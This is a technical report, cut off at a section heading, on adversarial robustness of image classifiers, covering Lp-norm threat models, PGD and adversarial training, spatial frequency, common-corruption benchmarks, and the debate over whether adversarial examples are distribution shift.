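# Frequency-Based Perturbations and the Limits of Lp-Norm Threat Models in Adversarial Robustness

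## Perturbation size, threat models and spatial frequency

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "frog" or "truck". Most are neural networks, whose parameters are adjusted during training until they label many example pictures correctly. A trained network can be highly accurate on ordinary photographs and still give a wrong answer after a change to the pixel values too small for a person to see. The study of such failures is called adversarial robustness. Researchers usually fix a maximum size for the change and call a classifier robust on an image if no change up to that size makes its answer wrong. In 2019, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued in the online journal *Distill* that this test is misleading, because the standard defence protects against fine-grained changes and can make a classifier worse on smooth ones such as fog. Their objection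 depends on two properties of a change, its size and its spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across the image.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

CIFAR-10 is a widely used set of colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) follow the common practice of rescaling these values to between 0 and 1, and treat an image as a single vector $x$ of the rescaled values. A perturbation $\delta$ is a second vector of the same length, added to $x$ value by value. One stored brightness level equals 1/255, or about 0.004, after rescaling, so perturbation sizes are often given as multiples of 1/255.

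An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong although its correct label has not changed. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark for robust classifiers, write this as two conditions. Let $f(x)_c$ be the score that the classifier gives to class $c$, let $y$ be the correct label, and let $\Delta$ be the set of perturbations open to the attacker. The attack succeeds if

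$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \delta\in\Delta .$$

Perturbations in $\Delta$ must not change an image's correct label. An attacker allowed to make any change could paint a truck over a frog, and "truck" would then be the correct label.

A threat model sets out which changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds the attacker's goal. Some attackers want any wrong answer, while others want a particular one. The author of a malicious program, for example, gains only if the detector classifies it as harmless. Attackers are usually divided into white-box attackers, who have the model and all its parameters, and black-box attackers, who can at most send inputs and read the outputs. The paper recommends testing against white-box attackers, since a model that withstands an attacker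 with full knowledge also withstands one with partial knowledge, but the reverse does not hold. It also points out that without a threat model, a defence's claim is either impossible or trivial to refute.

### Measuring the size of a change

For images, nearly every threat model limits the attacker through an Lp norm, a measure of the size of a pixel change:

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

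With $p=2$ this is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the L2 norm. As $p$ grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and the limit is the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. The L0 "norm" counts the pixels that differ and does not come from the formula. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once even if all three of its colour values change.

The Lp ball around an image contains every image within a fixed Lp distance, epsilon, of it. Croce and colleagues use an epsilon of 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for L-infinity on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took these limits from earlier researchers, who chose them so that no allowed change should alter the correct label. If epsilon grows much larger, some allowed changes do alter it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning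 Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, observe that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a plain grey square.

The two CIFAR-10 balls have very different shapes, and neither contains the other. The L-infinity ball is a cube in 3,072 dimensions, whose corners lie at an L2 distance of $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255\approx 1.74$ from the centre, more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5. The L2 ball allows a change of 0.5 to a single value, about sixteen times the L-infinity limit, but only about 2.3/255 per value if the change is spread evenly over the whole image. Separately, Carlini and Wagner state that no such distance perfectly measures what people see as similar.

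The ideal score for a classifier under a given threat model would be the share of test images on which no allowed perturbation causes an error. Croce and colleagues note that computing this share exactly for Lp balls is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so in practice researchers estimate it by attacking the model. In this report, robust accuracy means the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the stated threat model. It is an upper bound on the ideal score, because a better attack can only lower it. Certification methods give a lower bound, often a loose one, by proving for individual images that no allowed perturbation succeeds. To keep the upper bound tight, RobustBench runs four different attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

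### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The most common attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss function $L(\theta,x,y)$, a number that is large when a network with parameters $\theta$ does badly on image $x$ with label $y$. Training changes $\theta$ to lower the loss. PGD leaves the network alone and changes the image to raise it. In the L-infinity version of Mądry and colleagues, each step is

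$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises. The attack moves every value by the same small amount $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then returns the result to the allowed ball. For L-infinity, this means cutting back any value that has moved further than epsilon from the original. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against seven steps of size 2/255 with an epsilon of 8/255, from a random starting point inside the ball. Seven steps could move a value by as much as 14/255, so without the projection it could leave the ball.

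Over a short distance, the loss is close to linear. For a linear loss with gradient $g$, the perturbation in an L-infinity ball that raises the loss most is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, which is why the step uses only the sign of the gradient. Zhao (2026) derives this from Hölder's inequality in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning. The perturbation raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, epsilon times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, so the effects of many negligible changes add up. For example, if a linear score has 3,072 weights, each of size 1, an attacker can move it by 96 without changing any pixel value by more than 0.032. In an L2 ball, the best direction is the gradient itself, scaled to the permitted length. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) uses this normalised gradient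 for the L2 version of the step.

PGD can fail to find an adversarial example that exists. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is good evidence about the networks they examined, but badly chosen step sizes or a defence that obscures gradients can still make a weak model look robust.

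Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Its objective, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. Each round runs PGD against the current network to find a damaging perturbation for every image in a training batch, then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8 per cent under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2 per cent on unaltered images after standard training, which uses no adversarial examples or added noise. Later work improved on both of the adversarially trained model's figures. The best CIFAR-10 entry on the RobustBench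 leaderboard in 2021, which used extra training data, had 92.2 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and 66.6 per cent robust accuracy at the same epsilon.

The training objective covers only perturbations in the set $\Delta$, so it does not reward the network for handling changes outside the ball, regardless of how they look to a person.

### Spatial frequency

The Lp norm of a perturbation $\delta$ does not depend on where in the image the changes fall. Shuffling the entries of $\delta$ among the pixels leaves every Lp norm unchanged, even though it can turn a smooth gradient of light into speckle. Spatial frequency describes this arrangement, and is low for smooth shading and high for fine detail.

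The discrete Fourier transform makes the idea exact by rewriting an image as a sum of waves. For one colour channel of $N$ by $N$ pixels, with $a$ and $b$ numbering the rows and columns, the coefficient of the wave with $u$ cycles down the image and $v$ cycles across it is

$$\hat{x}[u,v]=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{a=0}^{N-1}\sum_{b=0}^{N-1}x[a,b]\,e^{-2\pi i(ua+vb)/N}.$$

The coefficient at $(0,0)$ represents the average brightness. In a 32-pixel row, the fastest possible wave has 16 cycles, so neighbouring pixels alternate between light and dark. Indices above 16 represent the slower waves again, running in the opposite direction. Many papers reduce the pair $(u,v)$ to one number, the distance from zero frequency, which *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (2024) calls the radial frequency.

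The discrete cosine transform does the same job with cosines only, so its coefficients are ordinary real numbers. JPEG compression relies on it. For a row of $N$ values, Maiya and colleagues write the $k$-th coefficient as

$$g[k]=\lambda_k\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x_n\cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N},\qquad \lambda_0=\sqrt{1/N},\quad \lambda_k=\sqrt{2/N}\ \text{ for } k>0.$$

Both transforms are reversible, so one can isolate a frequency band (a range of spatial frequencies) by setting every coefficient outside it to zero and transforming back. Papers set the boundaries between bands differently. Maiya and colleagues, for example, number 64 cosine frequencies from 0 to 63 and call 0 to 32 low and 33 to 63 high.

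With the scaling above, both transforms also preserve length. For the Fourier transform this is Parseval's identity:

$$\sum_{a,b}|x[a,b]|^2=\sum_{u,v}|\hat{x}[u,v]|^2 .$$

The sum of squares, called energy in signal processing, is the same over pixels as over wave coefficients because the transform between them is a rotation of the space of images. An L2 ball is round, so rotation leaves it unchanged, and a limit of epsilon on the pixels is exactly a limit of epsilon on the wave coefficients. The limit is therefore the same for all frequencies, and an attacker can put the whole perturbation into the slowest wave, the fastest wave or any mixture.

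Perturbations of the same size can have very different frequencies. Adding 8/255 to each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image makes the picture slightly lighter. Adding 8/255 to all three colours of one pixel, subtracting it from those of the next, and continuing in a checkerboard over the whole image produces a very fine grain. If the image's values are all far enough from 0 and 1 to leave room for the change, both perturbations have an L-infinity size of 8/255 and an L2 size of $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255\approx 1.74$. In the Fourier transform, each has exactly one non-zero coefficient per colour channel, of magnitude $32\times 8/255\approx 1.004$. The three channels together give $\sqrt{3}\times 1.004\approx 1.74$, as Parseval's identity requires. The coefficient is at $(0,0)$ for the brightening and at $(16,16)$, the highest frequency the grid can hold, for the checkerboard.

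| Change to a 32 × 32 colour image | Pixels changed (L0) | L2 size | L-infinity size | Where the energy lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values up by 8/255 | 1,024 | 1.74 | 8/255 | frequency zero only |
| Checkerboard of plus and minus 8/255 | 1,024 | 1.74 | 8/255 | highest frequency only |
| One value up by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | evenly over all frequencies |

The L-infinity ball is a cube, and rotating a cube produces a different set, so it lacks the exact symmetry of the L2 ball. A wave of intermediate frequency with a peak height of 8/255 has an L2 size of only about 1.23, because most of its values fall short of the peak. The cube still favours neither end of the spectrum, because the brightening, at the lowest frequency, and the checkerboard, at the highest, both reach its corners.

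### The spectrum of natural images

Lp balls are not weighted towards any frequency, but photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, because sky, walls and skin change slowly from pixel to pixel and sharp edges take up little of the picture. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) cites 1996 measurements by van der Schaaf and van Hateren for the empirical rule that the power of a natural image falls with frequency $f$ roughly as $1/f^2$. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses the same rule as the expected curve for CIFAR-10 images. Under this rule, a wave with 16 cycles across the image would have 1/256 of the power of a wave with one cycle. If a 32 by 32 image followed the rule exactly, the 48 lowest-frequency coefficients (fewer than 5 per cent of the 1,023 non-constant ones) would hold more than half of the energy outside the average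 brightness.

A change counts as high- or low-frequency relative to this profile. Gaussian noise, an independent random change to every pixel value, spreads its energy evenly over the spectrum. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, class it as high-frequency because a much larger share of its energy lies at high frequencies than in a photograph. They take the spectrum of the difference between the damaged image and the original. Blur therefore counts as largely high-frequency, since the difference consists of the fine detail it removed, while fog and reduced contrast mainly change low frequencies. They then discard the lowest frequencies of the difference and compute the fraction of its energy that remains. Their filter keeps a square of 27 by 27 coefficients out of 32 by 32, so this fraction would be about 0.71 for noise with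 a perfectly even spectrum.

The profile also means that perturbations of equal energy can disturb an image by different amounts, depending on their frequency. *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness* measures this with a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the image's energy with the perturbation's at each radial frequency. A perturbation of a given L2 size is small relative to a photograph's strong low-frequency components but can overwhelm its weak high-frequency ones.

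### Common corruptions

Fog, blur and sensor noise damage images without any attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test sets for such damage: ImageNet-C, made from the ImageNet validation images, and a smaller companion, CIFAR-10-C. Software applies 15 corruptions from four groups:

- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise
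- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five severity levels, from barely noticeable to destructive, which gives 75 versions of the test data. Where possible, the corruption varies from image to image, so every photograph gets its own fog pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a model performs on corruptions that were not in its training data. They supply four other corruptions, one per group, for use during development.

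The usual summary score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Let $E_{s,c}$ be the model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Some corruptions are harder than others, so the formula divides by the errors of AlexNet, an early neural network that serves as a fixed baseline:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c .$$

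AlexNet scores 100 per cent by construction, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error gives more weight to corruptions that AlexNet handles well. Ten extra percentage points of error raise $\mathrm{CE}_c$ by 20 points where AlexNet's error rate is 50 per cent, but by only 11 where it is 90 per cent. Some evaluations therefore report a plain average, either alongside the weighted score, as in *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), or instead of it, as on the RobustBench corruption leaderboards. Published ImageNet-C figures also come from slightly different image-processing pipelines, so small gaps between papers mean little.

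A low mCE can come from accuracy on undamaged images rather than from robustness. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 per cent, but it also makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on undamaged images, 23.9 per cent against 43.5. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's error on undamaged images from its error on corrupted ones before dividing. ResNet-50 scores 105.0 per cent on that measure, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100, because corruption increases its error rate by more than it increases AlexNet's.

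Corruption scores average a model's performance over damage chosen without regard to the model. Robust accuracy measures performance under the worst change that an attacker can find for a particular model and image. A model can do well on either measure and badly on the other. Random sampling easily misses rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials. An attack confined to a small ball around the image cannot produce heavy fog, which lies far outside that ball.

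Carlini and colleagues expect that a model which fails inside an Lp ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models, but they accept that success inside the ball guarantees nothing beyond it. Croce and colleagues likewise call Lp robustness necessary but not sufficient. This leaves open how much, if at all, Lp robustness helps against other changes to an image, and whether training for it can do harm.

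## Whether adversarial examples are a case of distribution shift

Before 2019, many researchers explained adversarial examples as flaws in a network, such as overfitting to a limited training set. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed them to the data, arguing that photographs contain patterns that predict the label but are too faint for people to notice, and that a network trained only for accuracy learns to use them. A small change to the image can then reverse such a pattern and change the network's answer. In a comment on the paper, Gilmer and Hendrycks argued that it described one instance of a wider problem, distribution shift, which is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. They did not dispute the paper's findings.

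### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives an attacker who may add any perturbation in the set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

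A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can push the second average below zero, so that the feature points, on average, to the wrong class. The definition depends on $\Delta$, so a feature can be robust to small L2 changes but not to fog.

An example based on a Gaussian model in the same paper shows why training for accuracy favours non-robust features. Suppose each image consists of two independent measurements. In one class the first averages 1 and the second 0.1, and in the other class they average −1 and −0.1. Their standard deviations are 1 and 0.1, so they separate the classes equally well. The most accurate linear rule weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. A typical image of the first class then scores 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. An attacker could bring that score to zero by lowering either the first measurement by 2 or the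 second by only 0.2.

Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total variance, the attacker in their model gains least when the variance is the same in every direction. The variance in photographs is far from equal across directions, because their power falls steeply with spatial frequency. If the difference between classes, relative to the variation at each scale, is about as large in fine detail as in broad shading, then non-robust features under this model would lie mainly at high frequencies.

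To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that look mislabelled to people. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose a target class and used 100 steps of PGD to find a perturbation that made a standard network predict that class, limiting the perturbation's L2 size to 0.5. They then labelled the perturbed image as the target class. They chose the target at random in one version of the training set and used the next class in the list in the other, so that every dog was labelled "frog" and every frog "horse". They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. They repeated the procedure with an L2 limit of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes.

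| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target as label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The next-class version is the stricter test, because the visible content of the training images points to the wrong answer. A network that learned from that content would call dogs frogs and do very badly on correctly labelled photographs. The trained network got 43.7 per cent of these photographs right and agreed with the shifted labels on only 16.2 per cent. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built the training set the same way but with an adversarially trained network, whose answers such small perturbations seldom change. The new network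 then learned the visible rule, agreeing with the shifted labels on 65.5 per cent of test images and with the correct ones on 5.8 per cent.

A further experiment removed the non-robust features. For each training image, the team started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to the original. Features that this network ignores still come from the unrelated image, so they do not predict the label. Standard training on the rebuilt images produced a network with 85.4 per cent accuracy on ordinary test images and 48.2 per cent under an L2 attack of size 0.25. Under the same attack, standard training on the original images gave 4.5 per cent accuracy and adversarial training gave 82.5 per cent. Changing the data alone therefore recovered much, though far from all, of the robustness that adversarial training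 provides.

*Distill* invited other researchers to examine these results. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran each reproduced the experiment with mislabelled images, although both were initially sceptical. Goh also tested another possible explanation, that a perturbation towards "cat" might add a faint trace of something visibly cat-like, from which a new network could learn. He found that this contributes a little when the targets are random, but found no sign of it in the next-class version. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from another network's ordinary mistakes, or from its answers on unrelated images. The original result may be one case of a general effect, in which a network trained on another network's labels learns what that network has learned.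 Even under that interpretation, the perturbations must carry something useful for classifying ordinary photographs.

### The comment by Gilmer and Hendrycks, and the reply

Their argument has four steps:

1. A model trained for accuracy uses any statistic that predicts the label, including statistics that people cannot see or would not use.
2. Some of these statistics break down when the data change, and the model then fails.
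3. An adversarial perturbation is the worst case of such a change.
4. Adversarial robustness therefore belongs within robustness to distribution shift, and research fixed on small gradient-based perturbations is too narrow.

The mislabelled images are strong evidence that models use statistics people cannot see. Gilmer and Hendrycks add evidence from a setting with no attacker, where networks can classify photographs from fine detail that looks like blank grey to a person. The errors of ordinary networks on corrupted images support the further empirical claim that some of these statistics fail when conditions change.

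Treating adversarial perturbations as distribution shift combines two claims. The first is that choosing the most damaging permitted perturbation for each image amounts to choosing the most damaging shifted distribution. This claim is definitional, and a proof is given below. The second is that the perturbation works because it breaks a statistic the model relied on. This claim is causal, and it could be true of some adversarial examples and false of others.

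A narrow problem can still be the right one to study, so the case for widening the research also depends on Gilmer and Hendrycks's argument that progress on Lp perturbations does not carry over to other problems. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on foggy and low-contrast images, and in their view Lp robustness has little to do with security or real-world performance. They ask for harder and more varied test sets.

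Replying in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that Lp-bounded perturbations are a very small subset of the changes that models should withstand, and expected other kinds of change to reveal more non-robust features. They questioned whether their hypothesis was already common knowledge. Most researchers, they wrote, had regarded errors in noise as a shortcoming that better models would not have. If the errors come from features that do predict the label, improving the models in the usual sense will not remove them.

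Engstrom and colleagues also said they had a different purpose, which was to show that models rely on patterns people cannot perceive. They call this a question of human alignment. A small Lp ball suits that purpose because it keeps the perturbation nearly invisible, and it does not have to represent the changes found in outdoor images. Their reply therefore defends the ball as a tool for studying what networks learn, but does not answer the criticism of it as a general test of robustness.

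### The exact form of the claim

Stating the definitional claim exactly requires a distance between two distributions of images. Imagine turning one distribution into the other by moving images about in pixel space. The infinity-Wasserstein distance looks only at the longest single move, and takes the plan that makes this longest move as short as possible:

$$W_\infty(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\ \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(x,x')\sim\pi}\ \|x-x'\| .$$

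Here $\pi$ ranges over all plans that pair images $x$ from $P$ with images $x'$ from $Q$, and the essential supremum is the largest distance between paired images, ignoring cases of probability zero. Two distributions are within epsilon of each other if some plan moves no image farther than epsilon.

Now let $P$ be the distribution of labelled images and $P_y$ the distribution of the images with label $y$. Allow an adversary to replace each $P_y$ with any $Q_y$ within distance epsilon, while every image keeps its label and each class its share of the data. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that

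$$\sup_{Q:\ W_\infty(P_y,Q_y)\le\varepsilon\ \text{for all }y}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x',y)\big]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

The left side is the worst expected loss over shifted distributions. The right side is the average over images of the worst loss within an Lp ball, which is the quantity that adversarial training is meant to minimise.

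The proof shows that each side of the equality is at most the other. For any permitted $Q$, the plan moves each image $x$ to some $x'$ no further than epsilon away, so the loss at $x'$ cannot exceed the largest loss in the ball around $x$. Averaging over the images shows that the left side is at most the right side. Conversely, moving every image to the point in its ball where the loss is highest gives a permitted distribution, because no image moves further than epsilon. The expected loss under this distribution equals the right side, so the left side is at least as large. This argument requires that a highest point exists and that the rule for choosing it is well behaved. Both conditions hold if the loss is continuous and pixel values lie between 0 and 1. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey of decision-making under the worst plausible distribution,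 gives a short proof of the same equality and traces its first version to 2017.

Robust accuracy is ordinary accuracy on a shifted test set. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, that test set is the original images after PGD has perturbed them. These perturbed images are a sample from a distribution within an L-infinity distance of 8/255 from the original. A stronger attack would find another distribution, within the same distance, on which the network is less accurate.

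The proof uses the ball only to specify which versions of each image are permitted. The same two steps work for the set of all foggy versions of a photograph, and they show that an attacker who picks the worst fog for every photograph is choosing the worst distribution of foggy photographs. Adversarial examples can therefore always be framed as distribution shift, as Gilmer and Hendrycks propose, and this framing doesn't favour one kind of change over another. The substantive dispute is about which shifts to include and whether to score a model on their average or their worst case.

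| Permitted changes | Scored on the average | Scored on the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to pixel values | accuracy in faint random noise | robust accuracy in an Lp ball |
| Fog, blur, reduced contrast and the like | CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C | accuracy under the most damaging fog or blur for each image |

The choice of distance between distributions also matters. Suppose that fog moves one photograph in a hundred by an L2 distance of 10, or typically 0.18 per pixel value. If the foggy pictures lie far from every ordinary one, the new distribution falls outside an infinity-Wasserstein ball of radius 0.5 around the original, although 99 per cent of the pictures are unchanged. The 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the pictures must move to turn one distribution into the other, is at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. For that distance, Kuhn and colleagues show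 that when the loss is convex and its slope is limited, the worst-case distributions can arise from moving an ever smaller share of the data ever further.

*Adversarial robustness inside a ball does give some protection against shifts measured by this average distance.* *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) contains a bound that, for a classifier, reads

$$\text{error on } Q\;\le\;\text{share of images with an error within distance } R\;+\;\frac{W_1(P,Q)}{R}.$$

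If the model gets an image wrong after the shift, the image has moved either by at most $R$, and is included in the first term, or by more than $R$. The average move is $W_1$, so at most a fraction $W_1/R$ of the images can have moved further than $R$, and this fraction is the second term. With fog on one photograph in a hundred and $R=0.5$, the second term is 0.2. With the same fog on every photograph, it is 20. An error rate can't exceed 1 anyway, so in that case an L2 guarantee of radius 0.5 gives no useful bound on the error rate.

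### Attackers who adapt to the model

Fog does not depend on the classifier, but the adversary in the proof above builds the worst distribution from the classifier's own loss, so the distribution changes with the model. Suppose that every test image has two permitted perturbations, and that model A fails only on the first and model B only on the second. A stored test set of the perturbations that defeat A would give A a score of zero and B a perfect score, even though an attacker could defeat either model on every image. A team can catch up with a fixed shift such as fog by collecting failures and retraining, but an attacker will look for a new failure after every retraining.

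One answer is that the theory of distributional robustness already allows the shift to depend on the model. The problems that Kuhn and colleagues survey have the form $\min_\theta\max_Q$, where the designer chooses a model $\theta$ and $Q$ is the worst distribution for that model. Gilmer and Hendrycks can therefore appeal to an established field.

Pydi and Jog offer a deeper answer by treating the attack as a game. For two classes, with the error rate as the loss and no restriction on the shape of the classifier's decision boundary, they prove that the game in pixel space has an equilibrium. It consists of a classifier and a pair of shifted distributions, one for each class, and neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. The classifier's ordinary error on this fixed pair equals its error under a fully adaptive attack, so the attacker gains no advantage from moving last at the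 optimum.

This result does not help much in practice. Finding the pair would require knowing the true distribution of photographs, and no trained network can implement an arbitrary boundary. Adversarial attacks can therefore still be classified as distribution shifts, but the objection counts against one way of acting on that classification. Gilmer and Hendrycks recommend harder and more varied test sets. These can measure robustness to fog, but because they are fixed in advance, they cannot replace an attack against the model under test.

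### Rival explanations

Other objections concern the claim about causes. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that result from flaws in one classifier rather than any property of the data. They do not fool other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful about ordinary photographs. He also built a dataset without non-robust features on which networks still become vulnerable if they overfit or if some labels are wrong. Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results and said they had never meant to claim that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that come from useful features from Nakkiran's kind, which it calls "adversarial bugs", blind spots of a particular set of trained weights.

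Gilmer and Hendrycks's explanation is wrong for such bugs, because no statistic has stopped being predictive. Their classification of adversarial examples as distribution shift still holds, since the Wasserstein equality is true regardless of why the loss is high at a given point.

Their description of the statistics as superficial is also questionable. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many non-robust features respond to small, recognisable parts of things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a network that stopped using its non-robust features would lose some sensible evidence along with the accidental patterns.

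A more general rival explanation is based on how networks store information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as a network's representing more features than it has dimensions. A layer with 20 units can have at most 20 directions at right angles to each other. To store 100 features, it must let their directions overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference does little harm when few features are active at once, and the network can learn thresholds that suppress it.

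Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attackers exploit this arrangement. If a target feature overlaps with $m$ others by small amounts $\epsilon_i$, an attacker can activate each of them by a small amount $\delta_i$. Each contribution $\delta_i\epsilon_i$ is negligible, but their sum can exceed the threshold. Because the features have nothing else in common, the perturbation should look like noise. That would explain why many attacks look fine-grained, without assuming that photographs contain predictive fine detail.

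Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability to attack rose with it, except for a dip when features settled into pairs with opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they could not control superposition directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately than that of normally trained ones, which they take as a sign of less superposition. PGD images activated about 351 dictionary features in the last stage of the network, compared with 126 for unaltered images.

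The evidence from small networks is causal, because changing the amount of superposition changed their vulnerability. The evidence for real classifiers is indirect. Shi and colleagues note that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values can score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so it is uncertain how well autoencoders identify a network's own features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), which covers small networks and vision transformers, concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but leaves open whether it is necessary.

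Any such account must also explain why networks can learn to classify ordinary photographs from mislabelled ones. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks encode overlapping combinations of useful features. A network with a different architecture could learn from these combinations only if it stored its features in a similar way. That could happen if the training data shape the overlaps, and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference* finds that correlations and sparsity in the data determine which features overlap. On this version, the data still play a large part, which brings the account closer to that of Ilyas and colleagues.

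The superposition explanation of adversarial examples is more compatible with distribution shift than its role as a rival suggests. A network can tolerate overlapping features because few of them occur together in its training data. An attack produces an image in which many occur together, which changes the distribution of features. Gorton and Lewis themselves informally describe adversarial training as minimising the worst expected interference over data from outside the training distribution. If they are right, Gilmer and Hendrycks correctly classed adversarial examples as a form of distribution shift, though they misidentified the mechanism in many cases.

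### Average and worst cases

A final objection is that high average accuracy does not guarantee high worst-case accuracy. Suppose that for every photograph, one random fog pattern in a thousand causes an error. The model's average accuracy in fog is then 99.9 per cent, but an attacker who can choose the pattern can reduce it to zero. Researchers who treat adversarial robustness as part of distribution shift, and measure shift only by averages, therefore leave out the part of the problem that concerns security.

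Gilmer and Hendrycks have two replies. The first is that many classifiers have no attacker, so the relevant measure is their average error under realistic conditions, and the worst case within a tiny ball may never arise. The second, stronger reply is that average and worst-case errors are connected. In their view, any model that makes errors in random noise should be expected to have adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues had considered this view and called it a natural explanation, but one that doesn't explain why models make errors in noise. Still, where the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the error rate in Gaussian noise determines the distance to the nearest error.

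## How errors in random noise predict nearby adversarial examples

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that a classifier's mistakes in random noise and its adversarial examples belong to the same region of image space. If so, the error rate in noise already implies mistakes at about the distance of small adversarial perturbations, and explaining them does not require a strangely shaped boundary between right and wrong answers.

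### Two measurements of one error set

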